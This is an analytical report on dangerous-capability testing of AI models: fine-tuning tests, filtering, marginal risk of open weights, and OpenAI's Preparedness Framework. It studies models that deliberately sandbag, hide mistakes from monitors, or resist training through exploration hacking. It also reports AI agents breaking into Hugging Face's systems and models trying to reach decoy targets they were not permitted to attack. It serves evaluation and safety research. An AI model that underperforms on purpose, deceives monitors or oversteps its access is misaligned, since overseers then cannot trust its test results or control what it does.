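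They also found useful signals in models that nobody had retrained. They used a linear probe, a simple formula that learns to make predictions from a model's internal activity without changing the model's weights. A model's internal activity can therefore contain information relevant to dangerous work even when its ordinary output doesn't show it. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* explains that harmful knowledge may persist in a model's hidden layers, the calculations between input and output. Anyone who downloads the weights can inspect those layers, which people with only hosted access normally can't see.

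Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes that its developers had excluded from its training data, and improved some of its dual-use abilities. As Maiwald and colleagues point out, the experiment couldn't establish how good Evo 2 would have been without that exclusion. It therefore can't show how much of the lost ability the fine-tuning restored.

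#### What it cost to undo a filter

Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and SecureBio, solved this problem by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the same models. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters and used the ESM-2 design, which learns to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. The narrowest filter excluded proteins of human-infecting viruses from the training data, and the broadest excluded all viral proteins and their close relatives.

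The filters made the models worse at predicting viral sequences and had almost no effect on how well they predicted others. The loss in viral prediction grew with model size. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved predictions of viral mutations' effects only 36% as much in models that had seen no viral proteins as in unfiltered ones. For non-viral mutations, the improvement was 99% as large.

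Filtering affected predictions for some viruses much more than for others. The researchers compared each model's predictions with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the model put the mutations in exactly the right order and 0 means there was no relationship. In the largest model, filtering out viral proteins lowered this figure by 0.124 on average across 31 sets of viral measurements. It fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. A developer that reported only the average could make its filter seem to work against influenza when it had barely any effect.

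The researchers then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins left out of their original training data. Even the largest model, which was the most expensive to retrain, matched its unfiltered version after at most 20 hours on a single H100 chip, or no more than $80 at $4 an hour. Recovery cost more in larger models, so filtering might be a greater obstacle in models much bigger than these.

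The estimate leaves out the cost of finding and preparing the data. This makes little difference for viral proteins, since most of the sequences are public, but it could matter a lot where the data is secret or hard to collect. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to such data. Their results give this some support, because their models needed examples from a viral family to predict its sequences well.

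Part of the lost ability returned even without viral data. The researchers further trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. Its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On 16 other sets of viral measurements, unrelated to the training data, the same approach closed 33% of the gap. A scientist with no interest in viruses might do this kind of training and restore some dangerous ability as a by-product. The filter still had some effect, because an unfiltered model with the same extra training stayed well ahead.

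These tests measure how well a model predicts properties of proteins, which is far short of designing a pathogen. The team also trained only one copy of each model and used one design, so the exact figures may not carry over to others. But the study shows why developers shouldn't count a filter as protection until they have tried to undo its effect, both with the data it excludes and with data it allows.

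### Marginal and absolute risk

Suppose fine-tuning shows that a model could be dangerous. The developer still has to decide whether publishing it would make the world more dangerous, given what attackers can already download or buy. This added danger is called marginal risk, and the total danger is the absolute risk:

marginal risk = risk if the developer publishes the model − risk if it doesn't

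Suppose the chance of a serious attack next year is 2.0% if the developer keeps the model private and 2.1% if it publishes the weights. The marginal risk of publishing is 0.1 percentage points, and the absolute risk is 2.1%.

The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* described broad agreement that people should judge the risks of openness by this marginal measure. The reasoning is that if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model protects nobody and deprives everyone else of its benefits. The marginal risk can be negative if a model helps defenders more than attackers.

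The risk a release adds depends on what the developer counts as available elsewhere. A closed model with equal ability is a poor substitute if it refuses the attacker's requests and its developer bans their account. An older open-weight model is a closer substitute, but it may be weaker. Zhang warns that comparisons of marginal risk can mislead because they need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

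A release can also increase the risk from other models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Fine-tuning the open model for biology or hacking and measuring its score would not detect this risk.

### How small steps can cross a threshold

When each release is judged only by the risk it adds, small increases can add up to a large one that nobody approved. For example, experts might agree that an open-weight model scoring 60 on some test would be too dangerous, while each developer follows a rule that allows a release to score up to 5 points above the best open-weight model already available.

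| Release | Best open model before it | New model's score | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42 | 46 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 46 | 50 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 50 | 54 | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth | 54 | 58 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 58 | 62 | 4 | 20 |

The fifth release crosses the threshold even though every developer obeys the rule. If the five models come from five companies, each company can truthfully say that its own contribution was small.

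Developers can make the problem worse by counting models that don't exist yet. A company might reason that a rival will release a similar model next month, so its own release brings the danger forward by only a few weeks. If the rival reasons the same way, both companies release their models, and each justifies its decision by pointing to the release it expected from the other.

One remedy is to compare every release with the models available on a fixed date, which would show the fifth model adding 20 points. Another is to combine the marginal rule with an absolute limit, so that no developer publishes a model scoring above 60, whatever else is available. Neither works well for a company acting alone. If a model scoring 62 is already public, withholding an equal one gives up the benefits of release and prevents little harm. The objection therefore best supports limits that cover all developers,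 and particular care by the first company about to exceed one.

The estimated harm from open-weight releases depends heavily on the baseline. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a forum essay, guesses that releasing the weights of AI models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. The baseline is a world in which nobody publishes such models and closed ones have good safeguards. The estimate therefore covers all the releases together, and any single release might seem to add little if others had come first.

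The 100,000 figure is one person's estimate, and the same essay says open-weight models may also speed up AI safety research and make society more aware of AI, which could reduce the danger from far more powerful systems later. The author thinks those later systems will probably cause most of the deaths from AI, so even a small effect on them could outweigh the earlier harm. By this argument, a high absolute risk isn't enough on its own to rule out a release, but the argument relies on a distant benefit that is much harder to measure than a model's score on a biology test.

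### Comparing a retrained model with untouched rivals

To estimate marginal risk, a developer has to compare its model with others. The comparison is unfair if the developer retrains only its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Suppose a developer's model scores 57 after fine-tuning, and the best open-weight rival scores 50 as released but would score 54 after the same training. The new model adds 3 points, but comparing it with the rival as released gives 7. The 4-point error equals the rival's gain from training. Under the 5-point rule, this error would lead the developer to withhold a model that qualified for release.

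This mistake errs on the side of caution, but the reverse mistake is dangerous. If the next company tests its own model without fine-tuning, scores 55, and compares that with the published figure of 57, it may conclude that its release adds no risk, even though the model might score 61 after fine-tuning.

The fairest solution is to give every model the same training with the same budget. But that multiplies the cost, and a method the developer created on its own model may suit that model better than others. A cheaper compromise is to retrain only the strongest open-weight rival, which an attacker would probably choose. To judge whether its model exceeds an absolute limit, the developer needs only that model's score.

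### How far open models are behind closed ones

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka uses general benchmark scores to put the gap at about three months for the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity alone.

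The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar result for hacking in July, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. It estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 separate hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The gap was about seven months in simulated networks that require a long attack, though the institute considers this weaker evidence because it used few networks.

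The institute also says it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it didn't tune them for the tests. An attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model for hacking could shorten the gap further, but these comparisons don't measure by how much.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking in September 2026. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind at hacking, one with similar abilities could appear around March or April 2027. Defenders have until then to fix the flaws such a model could find, and open-weight developers have the same time to decide what to do when their own models reach that level.

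The gap between open-weight and closed models also affects marginal risk. A release adds little risk if the model is only slightly better than the best open-weight one, but if it matches the best closed model, attackers gain several months of progress at once and no longer have to get past anyone's safeguards to use it.

### What open weights are good for

A fine-tuning test measures only the danger of a release, and a developer has to weigh that danger against the benefits. A 2024 report by the US government agency NTIA found that open weights bring more people into AI research, including those with less money, and make the market less dependent on a few large companies. They also let people use a model without sending their data to anyone else, adapt it to their needs, and keep running it after the developer stops supporting it. Özcan and colleagues expect economic benefits too, but acknowledge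 that direct evidence is limited.

Safety researchers also benefit, because they can examine and alter a model's weights. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier.

Defenders sometimes need models that don't refuse. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's AI agents. Safeguards on advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, had misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that openness helps people find and fix flaws.

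Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and wrote that the opposite seemed at least as likely. Anthropic sells closed models and many signatories benefit from open ones, so both sides have a commercial interest in the answer.

The argument that openness helps defenders is stronger for hacking than for biology. Defenders can use an open-weight model to find a software flaw and fix it, perhaps before an attacker exploits it, but a model that explains how to make a virus more dangerous doesn't give doctors a vaccine as quickly. A developer could therefore reasonably accept a higher fine-tuned score for hacking than for biology.

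A developer that is unsure can also release a model in stages, offering hosted access first and publishing the weights later. The UK AI Security Institute recommends watching how people use the model at each stage. Monitoring can reveal misuse the developer hadn't imagined, and the delay gives defenders time to prepare. But ordinary hosted users can't retrain the model, so seeing little misuse during hosted access is no evidence about what people will do with the weights.

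## The case for fine-tuning even when the weights stay private

Some researchers want developers to fine-tune every frontier model for dangerous tasks before release, including models that will only run on the developer's own computers. They accept that an ordinary user can't retrain a hosted model, but they argue that a helpful-only test can miss dangerous abilities that new prompts, better tools or specialised versions of the model will bring out later.

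### What Adler and Kokotajlo asked for

In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Steven Adler (2025), who used to work at OpenAI, argues that all leading AI companies should train special versions of their models to find out how capable the models could become at dangerous tasks, such as designing a new biological weapon. Companies that don't test such versions, he says, underestimate the risks. By his account, only OpenAI had committed to this testing, and its public reports did not make clear whether it was keeping the commitment.

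Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, commented that he was surprised and sad that this kind of fine-tuning was still not the norm. Almost three years earlier, in 2022, when his team was starting its work on dangerous-capability tests, he had warned that the tests would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of them. He recalls that everyone agreed and planned to use weaker methods for the time being. A test can be worse than none if it misses a danger and people take the low score as a sign of safety.

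A July 2025 comparison of companies' testing methods, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, supports the complaint. Its entries for companies that had tested helpful-only models list no task-specific fine-tuning. OpenAI published its gpt-oss experiment the next month, but that was for an open-weight release. In 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still described gpt-oss as the only known frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

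### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability, because it measures what the testers got the model to do, and other attempts might have succeeded where theirs failed. Removing refusals or using better tools can raise the lower bound but can't turn it into an upper bound. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accordingly lists helpful-only testing among several ways to reduce how much tests underestimate the worst case.

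To call a model safe because it lacks an ability, a developer needs an upper bound, a score that no attacker is likely to exceed. Testers can't try every prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more possible prompts of 20 tokens (short fragments of text) than particles in the known universe. They borrow a principle from engineering instead. Just as engineers design a building to carry several times the load they expect, testers can attack a model harder than its users could. On this view, it doesn't matter that users of a hosted model can't fine-tune it, because the test is supposed to be harsher than real use.

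Che and colleagues tried this on a small Llama 3 model. They used eight methods to make it "unlearn" hazardous biology, then attacked the results in 11 ways. Five of the attacks worked through prompts or other inputs, and six changed the model's weights or internal activity. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing would score about 25%:

| Version of the model | Before any attack | After the best input attack | After the best attack on weights or internal activity |
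|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Unlearned by representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Unlearned by erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Unlearned by tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester using only prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge. A helpful-only version would probably have given the same false impression, because refusals weren't hiding the knowledge. Fine-tuning restored most of it, and the researchers could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 training steps. The method called tamper attack resistance held up best, but the model it produced often didn't write fluently.

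Fine-tuning recovered more than the best input attacks did, and models vulnerable to one tended to be vulnerable to the other. This is the most relevant result for hosted models, because a tester could use fine-tuning to make a cautious estimate of what future prompts might achieve. However, the evidence comes from small models and mostly concerns knowledge that the original model plainly had.

Even a fine-tuned model's score is not a true upper bound, since someone with better data or methods might push the model further. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that attacks on the weights give "tighter upper bounds", but this is right only if the tester's training gets more out of the model than the attacker can. That is a reasonable assumption if the attacker can only send prompts, but a much less safe one if the attacker has the weights.

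### Ability that a little training brings out

The case for fine-tuning a hosted model is stronger when the training is brief. If a model improves greatly after training on one example, it can't have learned much from that example, so most of the ability must have been there already. A user might be able to draw it out with a clever prompt. If the same improvement takes thousands of specialist examples, the training has probably taught the model something new, and someone who can only send requests may be unable to match it.

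One reader of Adler's essay pointed out that better tools built after release can also bring out a model's latent abilities. Adler largely agreed, and added that companies sometimes already have versions specialised for a particular field and don't seem to test those either.

A specialised in-house version might do harm even if no outsider uses it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that developing and using powerful models inside a company can endanger the public, and recommends testing earlier and forecasting abilities better. A company that plans to build a hacking model could fine-tune an early version of its general model on a small scale to learn roughly how dangerous the finished model will be and how much security it will need.

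### Models that underperform on purpose

Another reason to fine-tune is that a model may be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. It might do this to avoid restrictions or further training. Its developer might also cause sandbagging by accident, for example by training the model to stop refusing in a way that leaves it giving poor answers instead.

When OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to make deliberate mistakes and hide them from a monitor, the model hid most of them. The monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes on the same questions. On a set of programming tasks, the monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

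If testers can't count on noticing sandbagging, they can try to train it away. Several experiments have tested this on "model organisms", models that researchers taught to underperform.

#### One correct example can be enough

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, set up a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to identify those two models without knowing the password.

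The second team spent up to 160 person-hours questioning the models and examining their internal activity, and classified only one of the five correctly. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it got two right.

Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues trained each model on one test question with a correct answer written by a stronger model. This fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models, although the team ran out of time to try it on one of them during the contest. But models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, in one case by 10 percentage points on hard science questions, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

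The honest models also improved greatly at noughts and crosses, in most cases to nearly 100%. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the moves in the example. A large gain from one example is therefore good evidence of latent ability only if the model can't copy the answer.

Training the sandbagging models to stop refusing had no effect on their scores. This is a serious problem for helpful-only testing, because developers usually make helpful-only models this way. Training on a different task also failed to remove the sandbagging when a model sandbagged on only one kind of test. To remove sandbagging from a biology test, testers may therefore need to train the model on that kind of biology question, which is a small-scale form of task-specific fine-tuning.

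Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that sandbag because of their own goals. Both sandbagging models they tested also came from the same Llama model.

#### Reinforcement learning can fail

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to fine-tune gpt-oss, and this method has a weakness that training on correct examples doesn't share. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own training material by attempting the task. In a common version, it makes a group of attempts at each question, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest:

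training signal from an attempt ∝ its reward − the group's average reward

Suppose a model makes eight attempts, each earning a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the training signal for each attempt is its reward minus the average. If one attempt succeeds, the average is 0.125, so the success gets a signal of 0.875 and the algorithm makes that behaviour more common. If all eight fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that never tries the right approach can therefore keep its ability hidden throughout training.

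In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to exploit this. One learned to pick the shortest option in multiple-choice biology questions, and reinforcement learning didn't improve its accuracy. Another tried to pick any wrong answer. Its accuracy rose from 25% to over 50%, so it must have sometimes picked the right one by mistake.

They also built a setting where the model could search for information, modelled on the gpt-oss biology experiment. Whenever a tag marked the question as part of an evaluation, the model used search terms too broad to help, such as "biology studies" when it needed the name of a particular virus. Reinforcement learning taught it to search more often, but its accuracy on the tagged questions fell.

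Training the same model on correct examples raised its accuracy on tagged questions from 80% to 98% in ten steps. On programming tasks, examples from a smaller model were enough to restore full performance in about 100 steps.

Jang and colleagues had to train their models to resist reinforcement learning, and a monitor could distinguish these models from ones that lacked the ability being tested. They found that current frontier models can reason about holding back if they know enough about their training, but that isn't evidence that any has done so successfully. Even so, a fine-tuning test should include some training on correct examples, because a model that doesn't improve under reinforcement learning alone could lack the ability or could have never tried.

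#### When nobody has the right answers

Correct examples may not exist for the tasks that matter most. Testers may not be able to demonstrate how to find unknown software flaws or design something no expert has designed.

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied a version of this problem in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagined a company that uses a strong model to look for security flaws and has only a weaker, trusted model to check its work. In their test, the strong model could find about 71% of the hard flaws and the weak one about 8%. They then trained the strong model to report easy flaws and conceal hard ones, which it still identified in its hidden reasoning.

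Repeated questioning could overcome sandbagging in earlier models, as could training on material unrelated to the task. The new model resisted both much better. It even resisted training on chat replies written in the style of a pirate, which had worked on earlier models and which its makers had not prepared it for. Its resistance to training was only partial, and Finke and colleagues say that stronger methods may succeed. But their result means testers can't assume that a little training of any kind will remove sandbagging.

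Testers may also be able to recover hidden ability without retraining. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's internal activity when it answers honestly with its activity when it sandbags, using about 40 pairs of recordings. The tester uses the difference to push the model towards honest answers. The method fell short on a model with an extra defence in its internal activity. It also needs examples of honest behaviour, and a tester who suspects a real model of sandbagging may not have any.

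### Objections to fine-tuning every model

A thorough fine-tuning test takes specialist data, computing power and time. Even a standard attack can vary in the training method, the number of steps and how much each step changes the weights, so *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says exhaustive testing is unaffordable. Companies also release models in quick succession. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks later. A test on the scale of the gpt-oss experiment, in both biology and hacking, would be hard to complete for every release.

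This objection applies less to short training runs. The same paper notes that attacks using thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A run on a frontier model would cost more, but a developer could still train every model on a few correct examples and save the full test for models near a threshold.

The gain from the extra training is hard to predict. Opponents can also argue that it will be small, because extensive reinforcement learning may have already brought out most of a model's ability, as seems to have happened with gpt-oss. But GPT-5.5-Cyber, one of OpenAI's later hacking models, beat the general model it came from by about 4 percentage points on one test and about 14 on another, though fewer refusals may explain some of the difference. Even a 4-point gain could decide a close case.

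A more serious worry is that the test creates the danger it is meant to assess. A stolen helpful-only model is already dangerous, and a fine-tuned one would also give the thief extra skill. An insider could misuse the fine-tuned model, and its training data would be dangerous too.

The model could also do harm during the test. OpenAI's AI agents were running the hacking test ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks afterwards to improve isolation and monitoring. It later built a simulated version of the test containing decoy targets the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did. Training a model to be a better attacker could make such an accident more damaging.

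Developers can reduce these dangers, but not remove them entirely, by testing on isolated computers, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks and deleting the trained weights afterwards. For a model that is clearly below a threshold, creating a specialised version may be riskier than leaving a small uncertainty about its ability.

Finally, a high score after fine-tuning may reflect abilities that no real attacker has. Restricting a hosted model because of that score could deprive doctors and security workers of help without stopping anyone. Supporters of fine-tuning can reply that they want an upper bound, which should err on the high side. But if a test deliberately overstates what users can do, a high score isn't good evidence that the model is dangerous to offer.

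### When fine-tuning could change the verdict

Fine-tuning gives the tester an advantage over a hosted model's users, so a low score after fine-tuning is good evidence that the model isn't dangerous. A high score on a helpful-only test is good evidence that the model is dangerous if its safeguards fail, because anyone who gets past them can use what the tester used.

The invented scores below assume a threshold of 60:

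| Helpful-only score | Score after fine-tuning | What the developer can conclude about a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | Not needed | It has reached the threshold |
| 54 | 57 | It is probably below the threshold |
| 54 | 68 | Training can take it over the threshold, but users may be unable to do the same |
| 15 | Probably not needed | It is below the threshold, unless it is sandbagging |

Fine-tuning can't change the verdict in the first row and probably wouldn't change it in the last. It matters most when the helpful-only score is just short of the threshold. If fine-tuning raises the score above the threshold, the developer should find out how much training that took. A gain from a few examples suggests that users might find another way to get the same ability from the model.

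Astra came close to the warning line on one of the four biology tests that OpenAI now uses for the Critical level. In that test, a model predicts how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble. Astra's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, and the warning line was 0.600. Astra was further from the line on the other three tests, and OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical in biology.

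Fine-tuning Astra on similar data would have made that conclusion firmer. The gain might have been small, since the test already gives the model 5,000 labelled examples and the software to analyse them. Even a higher score would not have been conclusive, because predicting how a harmless virus assembles is only a stand-in for designing a dangerous one.

### How Astra came to be rated Critical

OpenAI first announced that it couldn't rule out danger from hacking, then announced less than four weeks later that it had confirmed the danger. A model reaches the Critical level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

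OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) reported that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It based this on a few days of internal results and expert judgement. Without waiting for certainty, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, strengthened protection of the weights, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training and testing.

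On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the threshold. Part of the evidence was its perfect score on ExploitBench, but the model may have remembered some of the answers. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one from its training and exploited that one instead.

OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

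The evidence also included the unguided browser attack described earlier. In a similar test, Astra took less than 12 hours to develop an attack that turned an ordinary user's access to a well-protected operating system into full control.

The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI has published details of only a few targets, while the first condition refers to "many" systems, so the rating still required some judgement.

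OpenAI could reach this verdict without an upper bound on Astra's ability. Astra had broken into the browser and the operating system, so Irregular's failures couldn't show that it lacked the ability, and fine-tuning could only have made it stronger. If Astra had narrowly failed OpenAI's tests, the company would have had to decide whether a better-trained version, or the same model with an expert's guidance, would have succeeded.

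### A safety margin as a middle course

The safety buffer described earlier, which allows for better tools, can also allow for what fine-tuning might add. A developer then doesn't have to fine-tune every model. It treats a model as having reached a threshold when:

helpful-only score + safety margin ≥ threshold

To choose the margin, the developer could fine-tune one model from each generation and measure the gain. Suppose training adds 6 points, and the developer doubles this to a margin of 12 because another model might gain more. With a threshold of 60, it would require stronger safeguards for any similar model that scores 48 or higher. It could then reserve full fine-tuning tests for models scoring between 48 and 60, where the result might justify lifting those safeguards.

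A single margin is hard to set because gains vary so much. A margin based on the smaller of GPT-5.5-Cyber's two gains would have been less than a third of the margin needed for the other test. A developer should therefore measure the gain separately for each kind of task, and measure it again when its training methods change. A fixed number of points also means little on a test where models already score close to 100%.

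OpenAI's August decision about Astra was, in effect, an unquantified safety margin. The company had taken a similar approach to biology in 2025. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* acknowledges that OpenAI's assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, and says the company wants to prepare in advance because the stakes are high.

Other companies made the same shift that year. According to the forum essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, developers had previously said their models lacked dangerous biological abilities, but their published tests didn't support this. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI then began saying that their strongest models might have such abilities, and relying on safeguards instead. This is more honest when the evidence is unclear, but it makes safety depend on how well the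 safeguards work.

If a margin is too wide, however, developers will restrict harmless models and slow down legitimate work. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that the model's safeguards would at first cause more friction than the company ultimately intended, including for people defending computer systems.

No ordinary margin would cover sandbagging, which could lower a model's score by far more than a few points. One model that Jang and colleagues trained passed about 65% of programming tests normally and about 20% when it detected a safety evaluation. A 12-point margin would have missed most of that difference. A developer that relies on a margin should therefore also train each model briefly on correct examples from the test, when these are available, and investigate any large jump in the score.

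## How OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties the test to the access granted

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI committed to testing models fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse, whether or not users would be able to fine-tune them. Since April 2025, the policy has tied these tests to the access OpenAI expects to give. It gives the example of releasing a model's weights.

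### The 2023 commitment

Two passages in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) deal with testing fine-tuned models. In the first, OpenAI says it assesses each type of risk separately because fine-tuning, tailored prompts or special software may bring out more of a model's ability in one field than in others. OpenAI therefore promises "tests against these enhanced models" to cover the worst case it knows of.

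In the second, more specific passage, OpenAI says it will test base models with good prompts, and also "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector without any mitigations in place". A misuse vector is a route to harm, such as using a model to develop a weapon. These fine-tuned versions would have no safeguards and would be trained for the dangerous task, much like the versions OpenAI later made of gpt-oss.

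OpenAI did not make this commitment depend on the access it granted. It also promised to test before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. But it didn't specify how much it would fine-tune the test versions or what data it would use, so a modest effort could have met the commitment.

A high score for a fine-tuned version wouldn't have blocked a release on its own. OpenAI used the score from tests without safeguards, which it called pre-mitigation risk, to decide how well to protect the weights and which safeguards to develop. It planned to run the same tests again with the safeguards in place, and it could release the model if this second score was "medium" or lower.

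This arrangement avoids one objection to fine-tuning hosted models for testing, which is that a high score could lead a company to restrict a model because of abilities its users can't reach. Under the beta, the fine-tuned model's score helped set the level of security against theft, and a thief could retrain the model to reach those abilities.

### The 2025 wording

In version 2, OpenAI still wants to test a model that almost never refuses, but fine-tuning now depends on access. The rule takes up two sentences, and its individual phrases leave OpenAI a lot of room:

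| OpenAI's words | What they call for | What OpenAI still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "are intended to approximate" | Tests that come close to what an attacker could get | How close is close enough |
| "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" | A test based on a particular attacker | Who that attacker is |
| "deployment candidate model" | A test of the model OpenAI plans to deploy | Which saved copy to test if the model is still changing |
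| "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals" | A test model that hardly ever refuses the test questions | What rate is negligible |
| "may require a separate model variant" | A helpful-only version where necessary | When it is necessary |
| "best presently-available scaffolds" | The best software tools that exist on the day of the test | Whether to count tools that only OpenAI has |
| "should be tailored depending on the level of expected access" | More or less elicitation, depending on what users will be able to do | What access to expect |
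| "doing finetuning if the weights will be released" | Fine-tuning before an open-weight release | The training method, data and budget |

The requirement about refusals is the firmest part of the rule, though OpenAI describes even this as part of what its tests "are intended to" do. The sentence on access is weaker. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its methods "should be tailored", whereas in 2023 it wrote that it "will be running" tests on fine-tuned versions.

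OpenAI gives the release of weights only as an example. By the same logic, it should also test a fine-tuned version of a model before letting customers train it through a paid service. But OpenAI could use the same sentence to justify testing less. If it planned to offer a model without web access, it could argue that it didn't need to test the model with a browser.

The phrase "expected access" also leaves a gap in protection against theft. A High rating requires stronger security for the weights as well as safeguards against misuse. Suppose a hosted model scores just below High in a helpful-only test but would reach High after fine-tuning. OpenAI doesn't expect outsiders to get the weights, so it might never test a fine-tuned version, and the policy wouldn't require High-level security. A thief who got past the weaker security could then fine-tune the model to reach High. OpenAI could close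 this gap without changing the wording by including such a thief in its threat model.

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, makes most of these decisions, approves the threat models and reviews the test results. OpenAI's top leadership can reject the group's recommendations or decide without it, but the board of directors can reverse leadership's decisions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes version 2 as clearer than the beta about how tests and safeguards fit together, but not "much of a commitment", because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it has to be that its safeguards work.

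### Adler's complaint about the change log

When OpenAI published version 2, Steven Adler objected that it had left the dropped requirement to test fine-tuned models out of its list of changes. He was right. OpenAI lists 12 changes but doesn't state in any of them that hosted models no longer need this test.

In Item 6, which comes closest, OpenAI says it is giving "more detail on our capability elicitation approach" and "will consider a range of techniques" to approximate what capable attackers could get from a model. Anyone who hadn't read the beta would take this for an addition to the policy.

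OpenAI was more open about other cuts. Item 10 gives safety drills a lower priority, and item 9 drops what OpenAI calls "the flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model". This ended the beta's comparison of results with and without safeguards, a month after Bowen and colleagues proposed that all companies report both. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately in a Safeguards Report.

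OpenAI also disclosed that it would stop handling AI persuasion risk under the framework, which let critics challenge the decision. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, for example, argues that a society-wide response couldn't deal with persuasion at the level the framework's beta version called Critical. Readers could challenge the change to fine-tuning only if they compared the two versions themselves.

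OpenAI may have left the fine-tuning change off its list out of carelessness, not to hide a weaker commitment. It introduced the list as "key changes", so it didn't claim the list was complete. The list also omits a change that made the policy stricter. In the beta, one way for a model to reach Critical in hacking was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". Version 2 requires this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is easier for a model to meet.

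Still, the change was large. OpenAI kept the requirement to test fine-tuned versions of open-weight models, but its leading models in April 2025 were all hosted, so the new wording exempted nearly everything it was selling.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2, doesn't mention fine-tuned test models or answer the objection. OpenAI may have made the change to save time. It says in the framework that it is releasing models more often and needs tests it can repeat quickly, and fine-tuning every model separately for biology and hacking would be slow. It may also have accepted the argument that testers don't need to fine-tune a model if its users can't.

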